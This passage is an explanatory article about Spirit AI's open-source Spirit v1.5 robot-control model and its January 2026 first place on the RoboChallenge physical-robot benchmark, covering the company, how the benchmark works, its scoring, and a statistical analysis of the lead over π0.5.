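# Spirit v1.5: the open-source robot model that topped the RoboChallenge benchmark in January 2026

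## What did Spirit AI announce in January 2026?

Spirit v1.5 is an AI model for controlling robots. The Chinese startup Spirit AI (千寻智能, or Qianxun Intelligence) released it in January 2026, when the model ranked first on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that tests such models on physical robots. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a series of movements for a robot arm.

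Spirit AI dated its first place on RoboChallenge to 11 January in the README of its public code repository, *Spirit-v1.5* (2026). The next day it issued a press release, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026). On 13 January, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the two leaderboard figures, a score of 66.09 and a success rate of 50.33%, in *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task, while the score also includes credit for partly finished tasks. Both figures are averages over Table30, a set of 30 tabletop tasks on four types of robot.

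The previous leader was π0.5, an open model from the US company Physical Intelligence. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a score of 61.84 and a success rate of 42.67% for π0.5. According to Aigazine, a small AI news site, its success rate was still 42.67% when Spirit v1.5 overtook it, and another open model, Wall-OSS, was at 35.33%. Spirit v1.5 therefore led π0.5 by about 4 points in score and just under 8 percentage points in success rate. The benchmark's own team, not Physical Intelligence, had prepared the π0.5 entry for the tasks.

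Xinhua reported that Spirit v1.5 was also the only model to succeed in more than 50% of its attempts. It still failed almost half the time. Qiu Jiefan, an associate professor at Zhejiang University of Technology, told Xinhua that the result was a significant step but that the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use.

Along with the ranking, Spirit AI published the model and the code it used for the evaluation, so that other researchers could check the result. Publishing both matters more on RoboChallenge than elsewhere because the organisers cannot see which model is controlling the robots. The benchmark's staff look after the robots, but each entrant runs its model on its own computers and sends commands over the internet. Yakefu and colleagues therefore encourage all entrants to publish their models and code.

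Spirit AI also said in the press release that most robot developers record tidy, scripted demonstrations. It said it had trained Spirit v1.5 largely on recordings of people pursuing a general goal however they liked, and it titled its technical blog post "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models".

### The company

Han Fengtao, Gao Yang and Zheng Lingyin founded Spirit AI in January 2024. Han, the chief executive, came from industrial robotics. According to TMTPost's *打破行业融资速度记录，具身黑马踩中物理AI狂热*, a Chinese business feature from July 2026, he left a state-owned company at thirty and started the robot-arm maker Rokae with Zheng and others, and the company delivered more than 20,000 robots while he was there. These robots repeat fixed motions in closed settings. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 persuaded Han that a general "brain" for robots had become possible, and he reportedly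 met more than a hundred people before choosing Gao as his technical partner.

Gao, the chief scientist, has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and is also an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he works on robot learning. The company's first results were single-purpose demonstrations of a robot that made coffee, in July 2024, and later one that folded clothes. It followed these with an early version of the Spirit model in March 2025 and its own humanoid robot, Moz1, in June 2025.

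Sources disagree about where the company is based. Xinhua reported that it was founded in Hangzhou, and *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (The Star, 2026) still described it as Hangzhou-based in June 2026. But Spirit AI (2026) called itself a Beijing company in a February press release, and Reuters reporters visited its headquarters there in September. TMTPost's *千寻智能变更为股份公司* lists the registered company as a Beijing firm established in January 2024, with a Hangzhou partnership among its shareholders. It also records that the firm became a joint-stock company in mid-2026, which Chinese firms must do before they can list shares. Gao declined to discuss any listing plans with Reuters.

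Spirit AI raised money quickly, most of it after the RoboChallenge result. The table is based on a chronology from the trade site RFID World, *3个月完成45亿融资！千寻智能具身基座模型超越英伟达* (2026), except for the 2024 amount, which is from TMTPost.

| Date | Raised (yuan) | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | nearly 200 million in seven months | Shunwei Capital, the fund of Xiaomi founder Lei Jun |
| March 2025 | 528 million | Prosperity7, a fund of Saudi Aramco |
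| July 2025 | nearly 600 million | the retailer JD.com |
| February 2026 | nearly 2 billion, in two rounds | HongShan (formerly Sequoia China); YF Capital, the fund of Alibaba founder Jack Ma |
| March or April 2026 | 1 billion | Shunwei Capital, YF Capital |
| June 2026 | 1.5 billion | US-dollar, industrial and state funds |

When Spirit AI announced its February funding, six weeks after the RoboChallenge news, it listed the first-place ranking among its achievements. In *Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding*, Zhang and Xing quoted Gao describing Spirit v1.5 as the first open-source base model in the world to surpass π0.5. Outsiders can't tell how much the ranking swayed investors, because large sums were going into the whole Chinese robotics sector at the time.

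The valuation passed 10 billion yuan in February 2026, according to Huxiu's *千寻智能3个月融资近50亿元 马云雷军参投 登顶具身智能基准测试全球第一* (2026). By September the 300-person company was valued at 20 billion yuan, or roughly US$3 billion, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), which put the total raised since 2024 at more than US$670 million. TMTPost's total is higher, at about 6 billion yuan. At the exchange rates in the Reuters report, US$670 million is about 4.5 billion yuan, roughly what the company raised in 2026 alone, so the Reuters total probably leaves out the earlier rounds.

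Xie Junyuan, who had joined from ByteDance in March 2025 to lead research on the robot models, reportedly left in April 2026. Guo Junliang, formerly of Microsoft Research Asia, was in line to succeed him. In June the next version, Spirit v1.6, reached first place on RoboArena, a different benchmark that played no part in the January RoboChallenge result. RoboArena's organisers then found signs of manipulation and removed the entry because too few valid evaluations remained. TMTPost, which reported both events, noted in July that Spirit AI had not responded to the removal.

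### How a robot learns to clear a desk

Spirit AI works in "embodied AI", which is AI for machines that act in the physical world. For example, one Table30 task, which RoboChallenge lists as "move objects into box", uses a Franka arm, a seven-jointed robot arm common in research laboratories. The arm is mounted at a table with several objects on it, and the instruction is "Place all the clutter on the desk into the white basket."

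Engineers have traditionally split a job like this among separate programs. One finds the objects in the camera image, another plans a path for the arm, and a third drives the motors. If the first program misjudges a mug's position by two centimetres, the arm will miss the mug even if the other two programs work perfectly. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, such as Spirit v1.5 replaces these programs with a single neural network that turns images and words into movements. Spirit AI argues that a single network loses less information between stages and behaves more consistently in long tasks. The RoboChallenge ranking cannot confirm that argument, because Spirit v1.5's main rival there, π0.5, is also a VLA.

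Roboticists call the trained program that selects a robot's next movements a policy. For the desk, the policy receives the current camera images and the instruction, then outputs a short sequence of movements. The arm carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. Each movement therefore affects the policy's next input. If the gripper nudges a cup and the cup rolls away, the next images may show a scene that isn't in the training data, and the policy must recover from its own mistake.

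The policy's actions in each situation depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers in the network that training adjusts. A saved file of weights is called a checkpoint. Spirit AI published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the same network without retraining it.

That training has two phases. In pre-training, the network learns from a large and varied dataset, usually pictures and text first and then recordings of robots or people doing many different jobs. This gives it a broad grasp of objects, words and motions, but no particular skill at putting clutter into a white basket. It learns that skill in fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of that one task. RoboChallenge offers entrants up to 1,000 demonstrations for each task, and Yakefu and colleagues needed about a day on a machine with eight graphics processors to fine-tune a model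 on one task.

Demonstrations mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, describes several ways to do this. For one small arm, the operator moves a second "leader" arm by hand and the robot copies it. For a humanoid, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset. To collect a hundred demonstrations of the desk task, an operator has to clear the desk a hundred times through the robot.

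Fine-tuning can affect a model's leaderboard place as much as the model itself. When fine-tuned only for the desk task, π0.5 cleared the desk in five of ten attempts. Another copy, which college volunteers fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks with only about 50 demonstrations from each, succeeded in two of ten. The gap was similar across all 30 tasks, with success rates of 42.67% and 17.67%.

### Why robot models are hard to compare

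A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed rules for marking them, and a leaderboard is the public table of results. Chatbots are fairly simple to compare because a tester can put the same thousand questions to every model, but two laboratories can't set up exactly the same desk for their robots. Nguyen and colleagues write that object positions, camera angles, lighting, and how heavy or slippery the objects are can all differ even when the task is the same on paper. So when one model does better than another, it is hard to know whether the model or the test setup made the difference.

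Yakefu and colleagues write that they have seen a success rate go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and model. Some of this variation comes from the people who lay out the objects before each attempt. When a model's makers ran the tests themselves, they shifted the objects, seemingly at random, towards positions where earlier attempts had gone well, and their results improved. For the same reason, a company's own success rate or its video of a robot folding laundry is weak evidence.

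Simulation avoids the problem of a room that changes between tests, because a computer can restore a virtual desk exactly every time. But simulated cameras, grippers and tablecloths differ from real ones, so a model that does well in simulation may do badly on a physical table. Gao told Reuters that simulators handle rigid objects well but have trouble with flexible ones such as electric cables. Physical tests are slow because somebody has to put the clutter back on the desk after each attempt and repair the arm when it breaks. As a result, many studies include only a few attempts, and luck has a large effect on their results.

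Yakefu and colleagues ran each model ten times on the desk task. CogACT, an open model from Microsoft, succeeded six times, while π0.5 and its predecessor π0 succeeded five times each. Of the three, π0 had the highest score for partial progress and π0.5 the lowest. These results alone would have given a laboratory no reason to choose π0.5, but across all 30 tasks it succeeded in 42.67% of attempts, compared with 28.33% for π0 and 11.67% for CogACT.

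Even with a broad set of tasks, a model's ranking can depend on which robot is used. Nguyen and colleagues tested five VLAs and compared their rankings across different robots. Agreement between the rankings was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical order. The Table30 robots are all arms that work at or around a table, so a first place there is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of robots. In the RoboColosseum tests, none of the models completed any tasks on the walking humanoid.

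## How does RoboChallenge test a model on real robots?

RoboChallenge keeps its robots at one site and lets developers anywhere control them over the internet. All entrants therefore get the same kinds of robot, the same objects and the same test staff, which removes some of the differences between laboratories. Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company that also develops its own robot model, created the benchmark with Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Dexmal appears to have done most of the work, since 35 of the RoboChallenge paper's 37 authors work there and the other two work at Hugging Face.

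RoboChallenge launched in October 2025, according to Dexmal's general manager, Emily Chen (2026), in *RoboChallenge Annual Report*. By May 2026, its robots had made 41,969 attempts at tasks.

### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to enter the "arrange flowers" task, in which a single arm puts three flowers into a vase one by one. The team first downloads the demonstrations for that task from Hugging Face. Each one contains video from the robot's cameras, at 30 frames a second, and a file recording the positions of the joints and gripper throughout. A sample record in RoboChallenge's dataset description covers 1,672 frames, or about 56 seconds. If a task had the full 1,000 demonstrations and all were that long, the team would have more than 15 hours of video.

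The team fine-tunes its model on these recordings, then writes the code that connects the model to the robot. RoboChallenge supplies a template for this code. It also supplies a mock robot, a program that plays back recorded data so the team can find bugs before running the code on a real arm.

Next, the team files a request on the website with the name of its model and the tasks it wants to try. Staff schedule requests by hand, and the wait can last from hours to days because they need to have the right objects and a tester ready. Meanwhile, the team can use its graphics processors for other work. The template program checks regularly whether the test is about to begin and loads the model a few minutes beforehand.

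During the test, the team's computer requests the current camera images and receives them over the internet, along with the arm's joint positions and the exact time of capture. The model turns these into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, which the computer sends to a queue at the test site. The robot carries out the movements in the order they arrived, and the team can't take any back. The team's computer can check at any time how many movements are still waiting.

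RoboChallenge's client instructions for a 2026 contest give the format of these messages. A movement is a list of target joint angles, or of target positions for the gripper, with a duration in seconds. For a two-armed robot, the list has 14 numbers, one for each arm's six joints and gripper. The images measure 224 by 224 pixels unless the entrant asks for another size.

In the template code, the arm finishes all queued movements and stops before the program requests new images. A slow internet connection therefore slows the robot but doesn't make the model act on an outdated picture. Teams can also write their own code that requests images while the arm is still moving and uses the capture times to work out where the arm will be.

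At the test site, a staff member sets out the flowers and the vase, watches the attempt and marks which stages of the task the robot completed. They then reset the table for the next attempt, up to ten in total. RoboChallenge posts the results and videos on its website, where participants can see each other's by default. A team that finds a grading error in its own results can ask for a correction.

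### Why entrants keep their models

Some competitions on real robots require entrants to hand over their model's weights, which the organisers run on their own computers. Yakefu and colleagues decided against this for RoboChallenge because a model depends on particular hardware and versions of several programs, which another site can rarely match in full. Entrants also can't fix problems unless they have full access to the organisers' machine. Other competitions accept a Docker image, which packages the model with the software it needs, but Yakefu and colleagues had entered such competitions and found that this did not solve the compatibility problem.

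On RoboChallenge, the entrant's computer contacts the robot, so it doesn't need a public internet address. Many entrants' computers don't have one because they share an address with others behind a router. RoboArena, the benchmark that later removed Spirit v1.6, does require a public address, because the evaluator's computer contacts the entrant's server, where the model runs, whenever it needs the next movements.

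Yakefu and colleagues also wanted to avoid a fixed cycle in which the evaluator sends an image and waits for the model's answer. Some newer control methods calculate the next movements while the arm is still making the previous ones. These methods need the exact time of each image and control over when each movement starts, and the RoboChallenge queue provides both.

However, because RoboChallenge's organisers left the models with the entrants, they could not verify which model produced each score. They could have done so by running the weights or Docker images themselves. In It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a former organiser of a Meta robot benchmark describes using submitted Docker images. This gave the organisers full control of the test environment, but running everyone's code greatly affected their hosting costs. Roughly 60 teams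 took part, mostly in simulation, and the organisers briefly tested three entries in the real world. RoboArena's method would not have solved RoboChallenge's verification problem, because its evaluators cannot see which model is running either.

### Ten robots and thirty tasks

RoboChallenge launched with ten robots of four types. Yakefu and colleagues chose types that were already common in research, could run day and night, and could return to the same position to within about a millimetre. The robots also had to be safe, either by limiting their own force or by being too weak to do much damage.

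| Robot | Build | Cameras | Tasks in Table30 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-5 | one six-jointed arm | 3 | 11 | fold a dishcloth; water a potted plant |
| Cobot Magic Aloha | two six-jointed arms on a moving platform | 3 | 11 | make a vegetarian sandwich; plug in a network cable |
| UR5 | one six-jointed industrial arm | 2 | 6 | put paper into a shredder; sort books onto a shelf |
| Franka Panda | one seven-jointed arm | 3 | 2 | press three buttons in order; put clutter into a basket |

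The UR5 is extremely durable. The ARX-5 and the Aloha break down much more often, but they are cheap enough to replace. When one of them fails during a test, staff stop the evaluation and resume it after the repair. The ARX-5 and the Aloha account for 22 of the 30 tasks, so a model's average success rate depends mostly on how well it controls them. Failing every attempt on the Franka arm would lower that average by less than seven percentage points.

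The tasks come from homes, restaurants and workplaces, with a few toy problems like those children learn to solve. Yakefu and colleagues kept them simple enough for a person to do without practice. They think a general-purpose robot must be able to do all the Table30 tasks, but that a robot that can do them all might still fail elsewhere. They acknowledge that a different set of 30 tasks could have met their criteria equally well.

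To find out what makes a task hard, RoboChallenge labelled each task with the difficulties it contains and averaged the success rates of the first five entries. A task can have several labels.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same image can occur at different stages | 3 | 5% |
| Soft objects | 3 | 8% |
| Exact positioning | 12 | 18% |
| Both arms needed at once | 8 | 20% |
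| More than one camera needed | 5 | 21% |
| The same skill at least three times | 10 | 22% |
| Different objects go to different places | 5 | 27% |
| Hinges or racks | 6 | 28% |
| Simple pick-and-place | 4 | 42% |
| All tasks | 30 | 22% |

All five entries chose their movements from the current images alone, with no memory of earlier ones. This is a serious handicap when the same scene occurs twice in a task. That probably happens in the task with three buttons, where the model can't tell which button comes next if a button looks the same after the robot has pressed it. None of the five entries completed that task.

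Soft objects such as cloth and paper are difficult because they change shape unpredictably and the robot has to grip them at just the right point. Yakefu and colleagues attribute the trouble with exact positioning to the models' small input images, which are 224 by 224 pixels. A network socket takes up very little of an image that size.

The RoboChallenge team had expected tasks with two arms, several cameras or many repetitions to be harder than average, but these tasks were not. Their explanation is that nearly every task in the set has at least one difficulty, so the average task is already hard.

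Four of the five entries behind these averages were versions of π0 or π0.5, so a weakness of that family has a large effect on the table. The lowest figure comes from only 150 attempts, of which seven or eight succeeded.

Chen later published the success rate of the best model in each category. Spirit v1.5 led on simple pick-and-place with 85% and on hinges and racks with 68.3%. Wall-OSS led on tasks where the same image recurs, with 40%. The best model with soft objects succeeded in just 13.3% of attempts, so those tasks were still largely unsolved. Comparing these figures with the earlier five-model averages doesn't measure progress directly, because the best of many models tends to score higher than an average of five.

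### Setting out the same scene

Yakefu and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the person who lays out the objects. They gave three kinds of tester the same two tasks, with a trained model for each. The "experienced" testers had recorded the original demonstrations and tried to lay out the objects in the same way. The "ignorant" testers had only the written instructions and their common sense. The "adaptive" testers were the models' developers, who wanted a good result.

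The developers got the higher success rates mentioned above. Yakefu and colleagues plotted every position where one developer had placed a box and marked whether the robot then succeeded. The robot did much better when the box was in a "sweet spot" of certain positions and angles.

Results were least stable when newcomers ran the tests. Newcomers didn't know how widely the positions should vary, so they could put the box in a good or bad spot by accident and make the same model look strong or weak. Experienced testers got more stable results, although people find it hard to reproduce a spread of positions from memory. The experiment covered only two tasks, so we can't tell from it how large these effects would be across all 30.

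To fix this, RoboChallenge takes the choice away from the tester. The organisers keep some of the recorded demonstrations out of the training data. Before each attempt, the tester's screen shows the first image of one of these recordings laid over the live camera picture. The tester moves the objects until the two pictures match and checks other details, such as the position of the table.

Each model then starts from almost the same scenes. Testers no longer need to know how the demonstrations were made, so the organisers can bring in new staff more easily. Yakefu and colleagues write that, in their experience, the results are even more stable than those of the experienced testers. In *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a later benchmark for tabletop robots, operators also match the scene to a reference image and a file of object positions before each attempt.

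Daylight still differs from one day to the next, and the cameras slowly shift out of position. Yakefu and colleagues leave these variations in on purpose because they think a useful robot should be able to cope with them. To check that the variations do little harm, they took the images from a typical moment in a test, altered the background or covered parts of the picture, and ran the models again. The models produced largely the same movements.

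That is reassuring about backgrounds, but the test was small. It compared the models' outputs at one moment and did not measure whether the robot still finished its task. A slight change in the output could matter a great deal when the robot is plugging in a cable, even if it makes no difference when dropping a toy into a basket.

### Stable scores and fair comparisons

Yakefu and colleagues call a benchmark stable if a model gets about the same result each time it repeats the test, and fair if two models come out in the same order each time. Perfect stability would guarantee fairness, because the order would never change.

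A test can be fair without being stable. Suppose two models are tested side by side on an overcast afternoon and both score ten points lower than usual. Neither score is reliable, but the two models can still be compared fairly. If one model is tested that afternoon and the other on a bright morning, the weaker model might score higher.

The leaderboard uses what Yakefu and colleagues call the benchmark protocol, which is designed for stability. Each model is tested separately, and the reference images help keep the starting scenes similar.

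Yakefu and colleagues also proposed a protocol for comparing models fairly. A tester sets out the objects, and the system then picks one of the competing models at random to control the robot, without the tester knowing which. Lighting, wear on the robot and any bias in how the tester arranges the objects would then affect all the models equally on average. They suggested that future competitions might use this protocol, but they had not put it into use.

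The comparison between Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 therefore uses results from separate tests. Differences in lighting, camera position or robot condition may have widened or narrowed the gap between them. The reference images make it less likely that object placement had a large effect.

### Specialist and generalist entries

Leaderboard entries can be specialist or generalist. For a specialist entry, a team may fine-tune a separate copy of its model for each task, and RoboChallenge doesn't restrict how. For example, the team can use all the flower-arranging demonstrations to train a copy that only arranges flowers. For a generalist entry, the team trains one model on several tasks together, and the model must identify the task from the written instruction.

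On the request form, any submission that covers several tasks at once counts as a generalist. A team with specialist models can submit them separately under one display name if they share a base model or differ only in their fine-tuning data. RoboChallenge then ranks the results as a single entry. The leading π0.5 entry, for example, looks like one model on the leaderboard but consists of 30 separately fine-tuned copies.

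Even a generalist model doesn't have to cover all four types of robot. The volunteers who prepared the first generalist entries mixed demonstrations only from robots of the same type, so they had one model per type. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), on a robot model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the generalist track the same way. A generalist entry for the whole benchmark needs four models, compared with 30 for a specialist entry.

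A specialist result indicates how well a base model can learn a job when it is trained on plenty of examples of only that job. A generalist result is closer to what a household robot would need, since its owner might want the table cleared and then the plants watered. The Qwen team chose the generalist track for this reason and called it substantially more challenging.

Training on many tasks together doesn't always hurt performance, however. The volunteers' generalist version of π0.5 cleared the dining table in three of ten attempts, compared with one for the specialist version. With so few attempts, the difference may be luck. But the generalist was trained on far fewer demonstrations of each task, so Yakefu and colleagues took results like this as a sign that real generalist models will eventually be built.

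RoboChallenge applied stricter rules to a contest for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. According to GigaAI's *RoboChallenge Track Guide*, a team's results counted only if it used one model for a whole group of tasks on a given type of robot. Staff started the tasks in an unannounced order. This would make it awkward to switch models by hand between tasks, but a program could still switch them automatically because the entrant's computer receives the written instruction for each task.

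### What the organisers cannot check

Yakefu and colleagues admit that a team could run a different model from the one it named. It could also enter as a generalist while secretly using a separate model for each task or, in theory, have a person steer the robot by hand. The public videos and machine logs would show how the robot moved in each case, but not what was sending the commands.

The organisers encourage entrants to publish their models but otherwise rely on honesty. As a more direct safeguard, *UMI-Bench 1.0* has operators check which saved model is loaded before an attempt and confirm that it is still in use while the robot is working. RoboChallenge's staff can't do the same with a model on somebody else's computer.

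The display name doesn't always identify the developer either. The Qwen team entered its model as "Lira_generalist" and disclosed this in its technical report. An anonymous name isn't evidence of cheating, but outsiders may not know whom to ask about the entry.

Yakefu and colleagues also acknowledge that their use of reference images can lead to overfitting. Because the starting scenes stay the same, a team could tune its model to do well on those scenes without making it better at the task in general. Keeping the reference recordings out of the training data offers some protection, but participants can see the starting scenes in videos of earlier tests, and a team that enters several times can learn which changes raise its score.

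Yakefu and colleagues had not observed any overfitting when they wrote the paper, but only five entries had completed the benchmark by then. The pressure to tune models for the benchmark has grown since, as companies have begun to cite their rankings in funding announcements. Running the leading models again from new starting scenes would test for overfitting directly, by showing whether their success rates fall. The CVPR contest made overfitting harder by using 30 new tasks, limiting how often each team could submit, and allowing only one attempt at the ten bonus tasks.

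## What do a score of 66.09 and a success rate of 50.33% mean?

RoboChallenge reports a progress score as well as a success rate because a model can do most of a hard task and fail only at the last step. Yakefu and colleagues also wanted the score to reward models that finish an easy task without fumbling.

### How RoboChallenge grades an attempt

Each attempt is worth ten points, which the organisers divide among the stages of the task. The robot earns points for each stage it completes and loses half a point for each retry, such as a second grasp after reaching for the wrong spot. If the points for a stage fall below zero, or the robot fails more than four retries in a row, the tester ends the attempt to save time. The robot attempts each task ten times, so the maximum score for a task, and for the leaderboard average, is 100.

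An attempt counts as a success if the robot completes every stage the organisers marked as critical. Yakefu and colleagues give the drawer task as an example.

| Stage | Points | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaches the drawer | 2 | yes |
| Gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | yes |
| Drawer is open | 4 | yes |
| Arm returns to its starting position | 1 | no |

Suppose the robot completes all four stages but needs two retries to grasp the handle. It earns 10 − (2 × 0.5) = 9 points, and the attempt is a success. If the robot opens the drawer on the first try but never returns to its starting position, it also earns 9 points, and the attempt is still a success. If it reaches the handle and turns its gripper but can't pull the drawer open, it earns 2 + 3 = 5 points, and the attempt is a failure.

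A robot that failed in this way ten times would have a score of 50 and a success rate of 0%. Two of the first models on the benchmark, π0 and CogACT, got those figures on the drawer task.

The two measures can rank the same models differently. When folding a dishcloth, π0.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and scored 24, while π0 never succeeded but scored 32. A score can also be lower than the success rate. π0.5 put a can opener into a drawer in eight of ten attempts, which would be worth 80 points if all eight were perfect, but it scored 77.5.

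The score depends on how the organisers divide the points among the stages. If pulling the drawer open were worth seven points and every other stage one, ten runs that failed at the handle would score 20 instead of 50. The success rate would stay the same, but it depends on which stages the organisers call critical.

### A lead of 23 attempts

Each model makes 300 attempts on Table30, so the 50.33% success rate Xinhua reported for Spirit v1.5 means 151 successes. π0.5's rate of 42.67% means 128, or 23 fewer. Spirit v1.5 scored 66.09 out of 100 and π0.5 scored 61.84, a difference of 4.25 points.

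Spirit v1.5's lead is smaller in score than in success rate because failed attempts also earn points. If every success had earned the full ten points, π0.5's failures would have averaged 3.3 points and Spirit v1.5's 3.2. The true averages are probably a little higher, since some successes will have lost points for retries. Turning a typical failure into a success therefore adds fewer than seven points. Spirit v1.5 led because it finished more often, and nothing in these figures suggests that it got further than π0.5 in the attempts it failed.

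The exact size of the lead depends on the table used. The figures above for π0.5 come from the ranking by Yakefu and colleagues, but their table of results by task lists a higher success rate of 43.7% (131 successes) and a score of 62.2.

A later table accounts for the three extra successes. It covers results up to early February 2026 and appears in *DM0* (2026), a report on a rival robot model from Dexmal, the company behind RoboChallenge. The table's π0.5 column totals 128 successes and differs from the earlier one on only two tasks. Successes fell from eight to four at putting fruit into a basket and rose from four to five at sorting electronic products. Regrading or a repeat test could explain the changes.

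Spirit v1.5's total had also changed slightly, to 153 successes, or 51%. Its lead over π0.5 is therefore 20, 23 or 25 attempts, depending on which tables are compared.

### How much of the lead could be luck?

A model with an even chance of success won't succeed exactly 150 times in every 300 attempts. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, roughly how far a result typically lands from its long-run average. Yakefu and colleagues report no margins of error with their results, but anyone can estimate them from the published figures.

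The simplest way to estimate the sampling error is to pool all 300 attempts and treat them as independent draws with the same chance of success. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Spirit v1.5 that is √(0.5033 × 0.4967/300), or about 2.9 percentage points, and π0.5's standard error is nearly identical. The standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.9²), or about 4.1 points. Spirit v1.5's lead of 7.7 points is 1.9 times that. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

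But the attempts don't all have the same chance of success. π0.5 stacked the bowls in all ten attempts and never sorted the books. Luck has little effect on tasks that a model almost always or almost never completes, so pooling the attempts overstates how much the average would vary if the same 30 tasks were repeated.

A better method is to calculate the variance of each task's success rate, *p*(1 − *p*)/10, add up the 30 results, divide by 30² and take the square root. With Yakefu and colleagues' task results for π0.5, this gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. The figures for Spirit v1.5 in *DM0* also give 2.0. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.8 points, and the January lead is 2.7 times that. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

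This estimate is somewhat too low because it assumes that a model that fails all ten attempts at a task has no chance of succeeding. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about a third of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues do print a margin beside every result in RoboColosseum. On a small arm called the SO-101, their best model averaged a success rate of 82.4% ± 3.2 points and a progress score of 89.0 ± 2.2. Their margins for success rates match those the task-by-task method gives with 25 attempts per task. The score has the smaller margin, probably because partial credit makes individual results less extreme.

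Neither calculation for Table30 accounts for conditions that affect many attempts together, such as lighting that differed between the two models' separate tests. If such conditions typically shifted a model's average by three points, a figure used here only as an illustration, the standard error of the difference would rise from 2.8 to 5.1 points, and the lead would be only 1.5 times the standard error. Testing the same model on all 30 tasks several times, on different days and with different testers, would measure the actual shift.

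On individual tasks, Spirit v1.5 ranged from 90 percentage points ahead of this π0.5 entry to 50 behind, so a different set of tasks could have given a quite different average lead. If the 30 tasks were a random sample from a larger pool, the spread of those differences would imply a standard error of about 4.7 points in the average lead. The lead in the *DM0* table is 8.3 points, or 1.8 times that. This is a rough guide at best, because the organisers picked the tasks deliberately. There is fairly good evidence that Spirit v1.5 did better than this π0.5 entry on Table30, but weaker evidence that it would do better on 30 other tabletop tasks.

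### Where Spirit v1.5 gained and lost

In the *DM0* table, Spirit v1.5 beat π0.5 on 13 tasks, trailed on five and tied on 12. These are the tasks where it led by at least three successes, followed by all five where it trailed.

| Task | Robot | Spirit v1.5 (successes out of 10) | π0.5 (successes out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press three buttons in order | Franka | 9 | 0 |
| Put fruit into a basket | UR5 | 8 | 4 |
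| Turn on a light switch | ARX-5 | 8 | 4 |
| Sweep up rubbish | Aloha | 6 | 2 |
| Hang up a toothbrush cup | UR5 | 8 | 5 |
| Put clutter into a basket | Franka | 8 | 5 |
| Open a drawer | ARX-5 | 7 | 4 |
| Stack coloured blocks | UR5 | 8 | 10 |
| Sort electronic products | ARX-5 | 3 | 5 |
| Plug in a network cable | Aloha | 0 | 2 |
| Turn on a tap | Aloha | 7 | 10 |
| Scan a QR code | Aloha | 0 | 5 |

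Spirit v1.5 led by 25 successful attempts in this table, and the three-button task accounts for nine of them. Without that task, its lead would shrink from 8.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

π0.5's result on the buttons is odd. It earned no points at all, although its predecessor, π0, scored 39 out of 100 on the same task. Something may have gone wrong when RoboChallenge's team fine-tuned π0.5 for this task, in which case the gap says less about the two base models. On the other hand, Spirit v1.5's nine successes are a real achievement on a task that none of the first five entries completed even once.

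Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret individually. A model with an even chance of success will succeed between two and eight times in ten attempts about 98% of the time, so a difference of three or four successes means little. Even the QR code result could be luck. If two equally good models had five successes between them, one model would get all five about 3% of the time, so one such gap among 30 tasks would not be surprising. The nine-to-zero result on the buttons is hard to attribute to luck, because equally good models would produce a split like that only about once in 8,000 comparisons.

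Adding up the results by robot gives a clearer pattern.

| Robot | Attempts per model | Spirit v1.5 successes | π0.5 successes | Spirit v1.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | 20 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| UR5 | 60 | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| ARX-5 | 110 | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Aloha (two arms) | 110 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Nearly half of Spirit v1.5's lead over π0.5 came from the Franka arm, which has only two of the 30 tasks. On the two-armed Aloha, each model had 50 successes. Spirit v1.5 was better at sweeping and cleared the dining table more often, while π0.5 was better with the tap and the scanner. These results gave laboratories little reason to prefer either model for a two-armed robot.

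On most tasks, Spirit v1.5 succeeded much more or much less often than its average of about 50%. It succeeded at least eight times out of ten on 13 tasks, including placing shoes on a rack, putting a cup on a coaster and putting a pen into a pencil case. On ten other tasks, it succeeded at most twice.

Spirit v1.5 failed every attempt at seven of those ten tasks: sorting books, arranging paper cups, watering a plant, wiping a table, making a sandwich, plugging in a network cable and scanning a QR code. It folded the dishcloth, shredded paper and stuck tape to a box in two of ten attempts each. Several of these tasks involve soft materials or exact positioning, which also gave the earlier models trouble.

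π0.5 had no successes on the first five of those seven tasks either, but its partial scores on them ranged from 29.5 for the sandwich to 60 for the books. The typical attempt at sorting books thus earned six points out of ten before it failed. A company that wanted a robot to shelve books would still have no use for it, but a researcher would know that the model had learned a good part of the task.

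### Re-scoring the videos with an AI judge

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) regrades RoboChallenge's public Table30 videos with an AI model instead of a human tester. It uses a process reward model, a network trained to estimate how far a robot has got with a task. The model scores each moment of a video from 0 (no progress) to 1 (finished), which gives a progress curve for the whole attempt.

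The project computes five measures from this curve, which PRM-as-a-Judge's *Beyond the Binary* explains in plainer terms:

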